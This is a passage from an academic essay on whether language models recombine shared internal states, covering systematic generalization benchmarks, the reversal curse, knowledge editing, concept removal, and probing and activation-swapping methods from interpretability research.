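Lake and Baroni returned to the problem six years later in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), arguing that an ordinary transformer could be as systematic as people if it had the right kind of practice. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules, instead of on one language. In one puzzle "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next puzzle the same words mean something else, so memorizing meanings doesn't help, and the network has to work them out from the examples in each puzzle.

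Lake and Baroni gave 25 people fourteen examples from one such language and asked them to interpret ten new instructions. The participants' answers followed the rules 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for the network, whose weights were fixed after training. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 percent right and the network got 77.8 percent. Some of this similarity was by design, because the training answers deliberately included mistakes like those people make, at about the same rate. The best version of the network got everything right when it always gave its most likely answer.

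The method also helped with SCAN. A basic transformer got 99.27 percent of the new "jump" commands wrong, and practice with changing word meanings cut the error rate to 0.22 percent. After this practice, the network could learn a word from a single example and use it throughout the language, as a speaker with a separate axiom for each word would. But it still got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new puzzle is of the same general kind as those in training.

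Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that even this is too generous. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 puzzles to check the network, each with three rules for combining words. If we ignore which nonsense word goes with which rule, 179 of these puzzles use a set of three rules that had already appeared in training. The network might have memorized the common sets and learned to match words to them.

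Woydt and colleagues also reran the trained network ten times on each question. On the three puzzles where it did worst, it got 41, 52 and 54 percent right. In one, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "three times", although the examples distinguished them. On questions they wrote for a different puzzle, it consistently grouped the words in an instruction one way, except in one with a similar structure, which it grouped the other way in six of ten tries. The researchers consider such lapses worse than consistent mistakes. Someone who always misreads a rule the same way may still be applying a rule.

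The low scores come from the worst three puzzles out of 200, so they are weak evidence of how the network usually does. Scores on the 21 puzzles with new sets of rules would be better evidence about memorization. People also got almost a fifth of their answers wrong. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the network is supposed to model an ideal system that never breaks its rules or actual people, who sometimes do. The stricter standard seems wrong for the generality constraint, since Evans allowed that our thoughts might conform to it only approximately. But a network that learned which *sets* of rules go together would have larger parts than one that learned each rule separately, and its overall score might not show this difference.

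### Large models and the problem of unseen text

All of these tests are hard to apply to the large models behind chatbots, because their training text can run to trillions of words and outsiders often can't examine it. Hadley's strong level is especially hard to test, because every common name will have appeared in every position. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves.

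One alternative is to use so many combinations that most of them must be new. This is the idea behind Skill-Mix, a test that Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023. They pick a topic and several skills at random, such as using a metaphor or displaying a self-serving bias, and ask a model for a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. With 101 skills and 100 topics, the number of combinations of five skills and a topic is

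$$100 \times \binom{101}{5} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{9}$$

For six skills, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ combinations, which would exceed the number of passages in a training set of $10^{11}$ short passages.

Most passages show few of the skills, so the combinations run out of examples sooner than this. Suppose that each skill appears in 1 percent of passages and each topic in 0.1 percent, and that they occur independently. (These figures are only for illustration.) The expected number of passages that combine a given topic with two given skills is then

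$$10^{11} \times 0.01^{2} \times 0.001 = 10{,}000$$

but with five skills it falls to

$$10^{11} \times 0.01^{5} \times 0.001 = 0.01$$

A model that regularly succeeds at combining five random skills can't be copying all its answers from its training text. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and took this to suggest that it was doing more than repeating that text.

The argument is good evidence against memorization of whole passages, even if the skills aren't quite independent. But it doesn't show how the model combines the skills. The model might write a phrase for each skill and join the phrases, which would require much less of it than using the same internal state for a concept in every thought about that concept.

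Questions about new pairs of adjectives and nouns test meaning more directly. A counterfeit watch is still a watch, but a counterfeit dollar isn't a dollar, so a model can't decide such cases from the adjective alone. In 2024 Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim tested language models on inferences like these, including some about pairs the models were unlikely to have seen. When the context settled the answer, the largest models drew the same inferences as people. Without a context people often disagree, so the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's answers. The two were similar for at most 75 percent of the items.

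A model could do well on a new adjective-noun pair by comparing it with similar pairs from its training data. For example, it might infer that counterfeit clocks are clocks because counterfeit watches are watches. In "Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?" (2025), Ross and colleagues built a program that reasons by analogy and also asked people to do so. Analogy worked for much of their data but did badly on some new pairs for which people and language models agreed on the answer. The researchers concluded that people and language models probably both combine the meanings of the words. This is some of the best behavioral evidence against interpolation, although a better analogy program might cover more cases.

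### Getting it right every time

A model with one reusable state for Mary should treat her the same way whenever she comes up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistent large models are, using 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same ability, but with different names, a different order of clauses or a changed picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

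The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in all. This probability averaged 85.8 percent for the same five models and was highest for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4 percent.

The measure is strict. If a model gets a question right on $c$ of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

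$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that makes one mistake but answers the other three questions in the group correctly scores only 5/15, or a third of a point.

The drop from 97 to 86 percent isn't clear evidence that models use a separate routine for each version of a question. A model that lacked an ability required by all four questions should tend to fail them together, but models mostly don't. Among the top twelve models, between 61 and 85 percent of the groups with any error had errors on just one question. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent, compared with the 77.4 percent that independent errors would have given. So a wrong answer rarely means that the model lacks the required ability, but a model that answers one version correctly may still fail a close variant. Both facts are compatible with shared states that sometimes fail and with a collection of local rules.

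Individual errors can be more informative than the totals. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Falling back on the familiar version looks like memory at work. There was also a clear case of failure despite ability. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. (A language model did the classifying, so these counts are approximate.)

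The headline figures are limited evidence about recombination. At least one model had to get each question wrong during the writing stage, so the collection isn't a fair sample of easy questions. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and on groups with no pictures, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent. The volunteers got 90.8 percent right, but they answered only one question from each group, once each, so we don't know how people would do on whole groups.

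### How regular human language is

Most of these tests assume that a competent speaker follows rules. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reply that human language isn't strictly rule-governed, so a model that breaks the rules may be doing what people do. On their account, speakers learn a vast network of constructions, which are patterns with slots that affect how we interpret whatever fills them. The slot before "ago" normally takes a period of time, so we understand "three rest stops ago" as a time.

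They also challenge an assumption behind SCAN. Lake and Baroni assumed that anyone who learns a new verb "dax" will immediately understand "dax twice". But "think twice" means to hesitate, and "work twice as hard" doesn't mean to work on two occasions. Color words are just as irregular, since green tea is more yellow than green.

This is a good reason to compare models with people rather than with a set of rules, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions work much like rules, and that the rule for "twice" was appropriate in SCAN's narrow domain. When a network has learned "run twice" and "walk twice" there, nothing in its training suggests that "jump twice" is an idiom.

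Irregular language doesn't show that thoughts are irregular, either. Evans's constraint is about whether someone who can think about tea, and can think of things as green, can think that tea is green. A person can do that while knowing that "green tea" names a yellowish drink. So when we test a model, we have to check that a phrase expresses the combination we have in mind. A model that gives "twice" a different meaning after "think" isn't failing to reuse its concept of *twice*, because "think twice" doesn't express that concept.

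### Different states behind the same answers

Suppose a large model passes the best tests we can devise. It learns invented words from one example each, uses them in positions where it has never seen them, and draws the right conclusions from the resulting combinations, however we phrase the questions. It can't have memorized the answers. A rule that only copies names wouldn't produce the conclusions, and similarity to known cases wouldn't explain success on combinations that don't closely resemble any of them. Shared parts of some kind are then by far the most likely explanation.

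We still wouldn't know from a model's behavior on new combinations which parts it was combining. Two models could both be trained on a lot of text about Mary, a pilot who lives in Leeds. The first has a single state for her. The second has one state for questions about her job and another for questions about her home, and each state can combine with any predicate on its topic. Training has given both of the second model's states the right connections, so the two models give the same answers, but only in the first do all the answers about Mary have a common cause.

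We could try to tell these models apart by teaching each one something new about Mary in connection with her job, such as that she has changed her name. The first model should also use the new name when we ask who lives in the house in Leeds, but the second might not. Asking more questions about Mary without teaching the models anything new doesn't help, as long as both of the second model's states are accurate. Invented words don't help either, because a model may handle a word that first appears in the prompt quite differently from a name that appeared thousands of times in training.

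## Teaching, changing or deleting a single fact or concept

Evans and Davies suggested studying how speakers learn, revise and forget parts of a language to find out how they store it. Researchers can study language models in the same way, and can make the changes themselves. If a model has one state for Mary, changing that state should affect how the model handles every sentence about her. When a change doesn't spread to other sentences, the model may have a separate entry for each sentence, or it may have shared parts that the training or editing method failed to reach.

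### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One set of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had thirty facts, with thirty paraphrases of each fact in the same order. A third set stated each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. They then asked the model new questions in both directions.

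| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the other direction, from description to name, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, nor did a small model trained on many more facts and paraphrases. But when the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time.

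Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries at each question. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the training text stated each relationship in one order or both. People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet, but the researchers knew of no human effect this stark.

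The reversal curse doesn't violate the generality constraint, which concerns the thoughts a thinker can have, not the facts it knows. A model that reverses a fact in its prompt can evidently handle both orders. The curse is evidence about how the model stores facts. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington did not create a single state that the model uses both when it reads her name and when it produces it.

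*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, a model that learns that a whale is a mammal should not conclude that a mammal is a whale.

### Reading a name and producing it

Berglund and colleagues suggested an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may add information about B to the model's state for A, because that helps it predict B. Adding information about A to its state for B would not help with that prediction. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented evidence that the training objective matters in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. On one reversal task, GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, got about 80 percent right, while Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, got none.

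Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether the reversal curse comes from how models get from names to individuals. They trained transformers on facts about thousands of invented individuals, giving both directions for some and only one direction for the rest. When each individual had its own learned list of numbers and no name, the transformers reversed the facts well, scoring 0.81 to 0.975 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Standard transformers got 0 percent right when each individual had a two-part name instead.

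Wang and Sun suggest that names cause two problems. One is that a transformer recognizes a name in its lower layers and prepares to produce one in its upper layers, but nothing makes it use the same state for the person in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn had a similar worry about unrelated states for John as lover and John as loved.

The other problem is that names overlap. Suppose a layer produces the state $a$ for one person from a pattern of activity $\alpha$, and the state $b$ for another person from a pattern $\beta$. If a training step involves both people, it changes $a$ by

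$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The first term changes $a$ in the direction that reduces the error. The second changes it because of something the model is learning about the other person, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. If both people are called Barrington, they probably do.

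To test this, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the next concept instead of the next word, which encourages it to use matching states for reading and producing a name. It learned to reverse facts, but it did worse when more individuals shared each first or last name, and the accuracy of deeper versions could fall almost to zero when twenty did. A memory layer that kept individuals separate helped a great deal. But predicting concepts required the researchers to know where in the network the concepts would be, and the memory layer required each name to stand for just one individual. Neither method shows how an ordinary model could learn to do this on its own.

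### Two entries or one

The most direct remedy is to train on the facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by reversing the training text while keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But a model trained on both orders may simply have learned each fact twice, once in each direction.

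In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined whether models trained to answer reversed questions store a fact and its reverse together. They used two training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, one method raised accuracy from about zero to 86.4 percent and the other to 45.0 percent. Accuracy fell back to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. For one of the methods, a probe couldn't distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

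That fits their results, but they measured activations just before the model answers, and the two questions have different answers. Both answers could still depend on a shared state earlier in the network. The probe was also able to detect only linear relationships, as the researchers acknowledge.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They trained a small Llama model on a hundred made-up couples. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, it learned that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. No training sentence gave the name of Bob's wife. When asked for that name, the model was right about half the time, compared with almost never when it had learned only the first fact.

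If the model had learned only a list of separate sentences, it would have no reason to answer "Alice". It seems to have connected "Alice's husband" with "Bob" and applied to one what it had learned about the other. It also learned a shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it gave Bob's wife as Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent for one-token names but only 10 percent for three-token names. This suggests, in line with Wang and Sun's account, that part of the difficulty is getting from names to individuals. At least some models can therefore share parts between the two directions, although ordinary training on one direction rarely gets them to do so.

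### Facts that a model has but can't recall

Larger and more recent models do much better on reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They treated a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. Among stored facts, GPT-5 could answer 82.9 percent of questions in the original direction and 74 percent of reversed ones. Letting it write out its reasoning first shrank the gap from nine points to two.

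Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and nine of the models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the connection in both directions and just have trouble recalling it. They compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue, or being sure you would recognize an answer you can't produce.

A small gap doesn't show that newer models learn a fact in both directions from seeing it in one, though. If a multiple-choice question is about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, a model that can only get from Oasis to the Boardwalk can try each option and pick the one that leads to the club. Written reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose bands and check them. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training text.

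*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, October 2026) separates storage from recall more cleanly. One model was trained on facts in five forms, such as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", and another on the same facts only as statements. Both then learned new facts, all as statements. The two models recalled the new facts about equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed greatly with the other forms. Changing the activation just before the answer could make a model recall a fact it had failed to recall before, or stop it from recalling one it had. The same change worked for other facts and other relations, such as currencies instead of capitals. The models therefore had a part that governed how they responded to a form of question, whatever the fact. A wrong answer to a reworded question is weak evidence that a model lacks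 the fact or stores it separately for each wording.

Language models sometimes represent the same fact separately in each language. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained small transformers on artificial facts in several languages. Models with the same architecture developed either one set of representations for all the languages or a separate set for each, depending partly on how closely the facts were tied to particular languages in the training data. Only the models with shared representations could use in one language a fact they had learned in another.

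### Learning a new word

Like Kate's name in the hundred-sentence language, a new word tests recombination more directly than a new fact does. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. In the training examples, the requests contained the new word and the answers shared a feature, such as flattery or being one sentence long. Across seven features, the new word moved Gemma's answers an average of 92 percent of the way from its usual style to that of the training answers.

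Everything Gemma now does with the word has a common cause, because a single list of numbers is all that changed. The question is how far that list is useful beyond the kind of request it was trained on. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma could often describe what the word meant, although its training had included no descriptions. They also combined new words in a single request and negated them, and report that this worked "quite well" even without training on other kinds of requests. The rest of the network could therefore use the new part in combinations it hadn't practiced, which is good evidence for reusable states. (It is limited evidence about concepts of things like vets or Mary, since the words stood for ways of writing an answer.)

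A word may mean something slightly different to a model than we would expect. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". That doesn't sound like a synonym, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 43 sentences to 16.

Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 training examples for each word, whereas children can learn something about a word from a few. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn words from a few sentences in the prompt. They trained small networks on 6 to 8 million words, roughly what a child hears in a year. Given sentences using four new words, these networks picked the one that belonged in a further sentence 72 to 77 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text, did about as well.

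A model can use topic as a shortcut in this task, because sentences that use the same word tend to be about similar things. The researchers therefore also tested Llama with unrelated sentences. They showed it one new word in "A ___ needs two people" and another in "She ___ at the group", and asked which belonged in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". Llama got 64 percent of such questions right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and extra training raised this to 83. The training changed only the embeddings of two special symbols, so Llama must already have had most of the ability it needed. But the test requires only telling one part of speech from another. When the trained model wrote sentences, it sometimes reworded the examples or made factual errors.

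### Editing a stored fact

Researchers can also change a fact directly in a model's weights, without training on new text. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes an edit as replacing the object in a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, an edit might change (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris) to (Eiffel Tower, is in, Rome).

A well-known method, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a table of weights $W$ in one layer as a memory. When the model reads the subject's name, it computes a pattern $k$, the key, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value that later layers use to answer questions about the subject. To make the model retrieve a new value $v^*$, we can replace $W$ with

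$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the value changes by

$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}$$

so the edit affects other inputs only to the extent that their keys overlap with $k$. (The full method adjusts the formula to disturb other stored facts less.)

This helps explain why, as Berglund and colleagues note, Meng's edits don't carry over to reversed questions. A question about which famous tower is in Rome doesn't contain the tower's name, so nothing in it would make the model compute that key before finding the answer. The edit would not change the answer even if the model had a single state for the tower.

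Other evidence from editing suggests that the model looks up facts about one subject in a shared way. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found that a related method, which edits many facts at once, did much worse when several edits had the same subject. The method used the same key for all of those edits but needed it to retrieve different values. The shared key results partly from how the method chooses keys, but such a key works only because the model looks up many facts through the subject's name.

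Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes who someone's father is, the model's answer about their siblings may have to change too. The edit should also hold when a question uses the person's nickname, and it should leave unrelated facts unchanged. Prominent editing methods often failed to produce these ripple effects, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

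According to *RIPPLECOT*, models did worst on questions that combine two facts, and performance generally fell further as the number of steps increased. Those failures are hard to interpret because a model may have trouble combining even unedited facts.

Whether an edit spreads also depends on which facts are involved. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared how learning each of two related facts would change a model's weights. The more similar the two changes were, the better an edit to one fact carried over to the other. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model uses shared parts for some related facts but not others. That would count against both a model that stores facts as a pure list and one in which every fact about the Eiffel Tower depends on a single state.

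### Removing a concept

Researchers imitate a stroke that destroys one word by finding the parts of a network most closely tied to a concept and disabling them. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues did this with BERT, an older language model, and found small groups of units that mattered most for a particular relation, such as place of birth. Disabling a group made the model much worse at predicting facts involving that relation, whoever the fact was about, and only slightly worse at predicting other facts. In Evans's grid, this amounts to damaging one column and leaving the rest mostly intact.

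In 2024 Yihuai Hong and colleagues identified individual lists of weights that make words connected with one topic, such as Harry Potter, more likely. Damaging such a list removed much of the model's knowledge of its topic. Training a model to stop answering questions about a topic left these lists almost unchanged and mostly kept the model from using them. A model that no longer talks about Harry Potter may therefore still contain the knowledge it needs to do so.

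The facts about a topic can all disappear together even if they didn't depend on a shared concept. Like Davies's speaker with the rows of memory cells, a model might keep many separate associations with Harry Potter in one list of weights.

Most of these tests measure whether the model recalls facts, such as where Harry went to school. A model could fail all of them and still follow a new story in which Harry opens a bakery in Leeds. It would then have lost what it knew about Harry but kept its ability to represent him in new combinations.

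## How to test for recombination inside a model, and how such tests mislead

If a model can still represent Harry Potter in a new story after losing its facts about him, the representation forms in its activations as it reads, so we have to look for it there.

### Information and use

Each of the two conditions that Millière and Buckner set for a representation, information and use, has its own test.

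Researchers test whether a model's activations contain a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. For example, they record the activations at one layer for many sentences labeled as having singular or plural subjects, train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. Including phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" helps because a probe that relies only on the number of the nearest noun will get them wrong.

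Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. For example, researchers erase only the information about grammatical number and check whether the model still chooses correctly between "is" and "are".

A state that passes both tests might still be unable to misrepresent anything. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state represents flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it, but if it represents flies-or-bees, it is never wrong. What it represents depends on what it is for, and Millière and Buckner propose a further test that assumes a theory of this. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural" from the activation, we push the activation toward "singular" and leave everything else in place.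 If the model then writes "is", its mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject as plural.

A list-like system can meet both conditions. Its entry for "Mary is short" carries information about Mary's height and determines the answers to questions about it, yet that entry may share nothing with the one for "Mary is tall". To find recombination, we have to show that the same state meets the conditions in many different sentences.

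### What a probe can learn by itself

Because researchers train the probe, it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the model. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could identify each word from its activation and memorize that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the probe to predict those tags. The model can't have learned the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. They called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

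$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On an older language model called ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe did about as well on the real tags, with 97.3 percent, but it also got 92.8 percent of the random ones right. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

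Random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas the real task requires telling the noun from the verb. The control also has to match the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have detected only how far along a model was in its written reasoning, so the researchers assigned one random label to each position and checked how well a probe could learn those labels.

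A probe for *short* could succeed on Evans's grid by memorizing cells. We can guard against this by training it on sentences about some people and testing it on sentences about others. But even if a selective probe works for new names, we need interventions to show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues decoded a property from a model's activations even when the property was only random noise in the data.

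### Swapping part of an activation

The most informative interventions replace an activation with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe the procedure with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation at some chosen place.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in the same place.
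3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", what it computes at that place matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Replacing a whole activation is too crude to reveal recombination. If we put the activation for "Mary is short" into a run on "Sally is tall" and the model then acts as if Mary is short, we may simply have exchanged one list entry for another. We need to replace the part for height and keep the part for Sally. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $x$ is the current activation and $x'$ is the one from the other input, we can do this with

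$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,v$$

The new activation matches $x'$ along $v$ and matches $x$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. For a part that takes up several dimensions, we do the same with several directions.

### Causal abstraction

To know whether a swap had the right effect, we need a hypothesis that predicts one. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether the relation is the same in both, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural hypothesis has two intermediate steps:

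```
P = are the first two shapes the same?
Q = are the last two shapes the same?
Answer "yes" if P and Q agree, otherwise "no".
```

Next, we find where the network stores P and Q, and choose two inputs. The first is two circles followed by two squares, so P and Q are both true and the answer is "yes". The second is a circle and a star followed by a star and a square, so P and Q are both false and the answer is also "yes". We then run the network on the first input but give Q its value from the second. P is now true and Q is false, so the hypothesis predicts "no", even though the answer to each original input is "yes". Replacing the whole activation would have produced "yes". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

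Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this puzzle fits the hypothesis. In earlier work they could not match P and Q to separate sets of units, but after rotating the space of activations they could match each to a set of directions. They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until swaps have the predicted effects. Because the search uses the answers the hypothesis predicts, it is powerful but can easily mislead.

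### A test on Evans's grid

We can use the same method to test for recombination. We pair ten names with ten occupations and write a short text for each of the hundred combinations, such as "Sally is a vet. She lives in Leeds." For each occupation, we prepare several questions that don't name it, such as what the person works with and what training they needed. Other questions ask who does a certain job or where someone lives. The hypothesis is that the model has one part for the person and another for the occupation, and that its answers depend on both.

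Half the cells are for locating the parts, and the other half are for testing. Number the names and the occupations from 0 to 9, and use the cell for name $i$ and occupation $j$ to locate the parts if

$$(j - i) \bmod 10 < 5$$

Every name and every occupation then appears in five locating cells and five test cells.

Suppose that Sally the vet, Sally the pilot and Mary the pilot are all test cells. We take the occupation part from "Mary is a pilot" and put it into the run on "Sally is a vet". The model should now say that Sally works with planes, and it should still say that she lives in Leeds. None of the three cells played any role in the search. There are fifty starting cells, four other test occupations for each name, and four other people from whom to take each occupation, which gives

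$$50 \times 4 \times 4 = 800$$

swaps of occupations. There are another 800 that replace the individual and keep the occupation.

Where we make the swap matters as much as which cells we choose. At the word "vet" in the lowest layer, the activation is little more than the word's embedding, so replacing it with the embedding of "pilot" amounts to editing the text, and even Block's lookup machine would pass that test. We should make the swap at a point where the activation already depends on both Sally and her occupation, which probes can help us find.

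Two comparisons help us judge a successful result. The first swaps the same number of randomly chosen directions, which should have little effect. The second runs the whole procedure on a list-like system. We could build one by giving each cell its own random list of a thousand numbers and storing the answers in a table, so that it answers every question correctly. A linear probe could label its fifty locating cells perfectly, because with a thousand numbers per cell it can fit any labels. A flexible enough mapping could also make the swaps work in those cells. In the test cells, neither the probe nor the swaps should do better than guessing, because the random lists have nothing in common.

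| Result in the test cells | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of swap work, and unrelated answers stay the same | The model reuses states for individuals and for occupations |
| Only swaps of occupations work | The model reuses states for occupations but perhaps not for individuals |
| Swaps work only between similar occupations, such as vet and doctor | The states recombine within limits |
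| Swaps of occupations also change where the person lives | The located part contains more than the occupation |
| Swaps fail, though they worked in the locating cells | The search memorized those cells, as it could with a list |

Swaps that fail everywhere are weaker evidence against recombination than a successful swap would be for it. The search may have covered the wrong places, the model may have attended to the word "vet" earlier in the text, or the model may store the occupation in a form that the search couldn't detect.

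Partial success is likely, and Evans's constraint allows for it. Suppose that 760 of the 800 swaps of occupations work. We could say that the model recombines its states but makes some errors, or describe an algorithm that fits perfectly by treating the forty failures as special cases. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice for the puzzle about shapes. They point out that we must prefer the simpler algorithm, despite its worse fit, to say that a network misrepresents a pair as matching. This preference is easy to defend when there are forty exceptions, but it wouldn't be with four hundred.

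### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A swap can have exactly the predicted effect without touching the state that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input, $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

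Take the input 1, so that the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1), and swap in the value from the input 5 along the direction halfway between the first unit and the second. The units change to (3, 2, 1), and the output is

$$2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$$

We would see the same result if the direction carried the input, but we have only used the variation in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one.

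Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be the same thing in GPT-2, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name swapping it removed. Swapping a single direction inside one component of layer 8 removed 46.7 percent of the preference. But swapping that component's whole activation removed none of it, and earlier research had found no significant role for the component in this task. When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5 percent. Swapping a direction in the main activations that pass from layer to layer removed 140.7 percent of the preference, which means the model then preferred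 the wrong name, and still removed 127.5 percent after the same correction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this correction can reject sound directions. When they apply it to the third unit of the copying network, the swap that gave 5 gives only 1.8. Their calculation both turns and shortens the direction. At full length the swap gives 5 again, but so does the misleading one, because removing everything that can't affect a single output leaves only one direction. Either way, the correction fails to tell the two apart in this network. Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious swap in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They would simply call that a failure to find anything.

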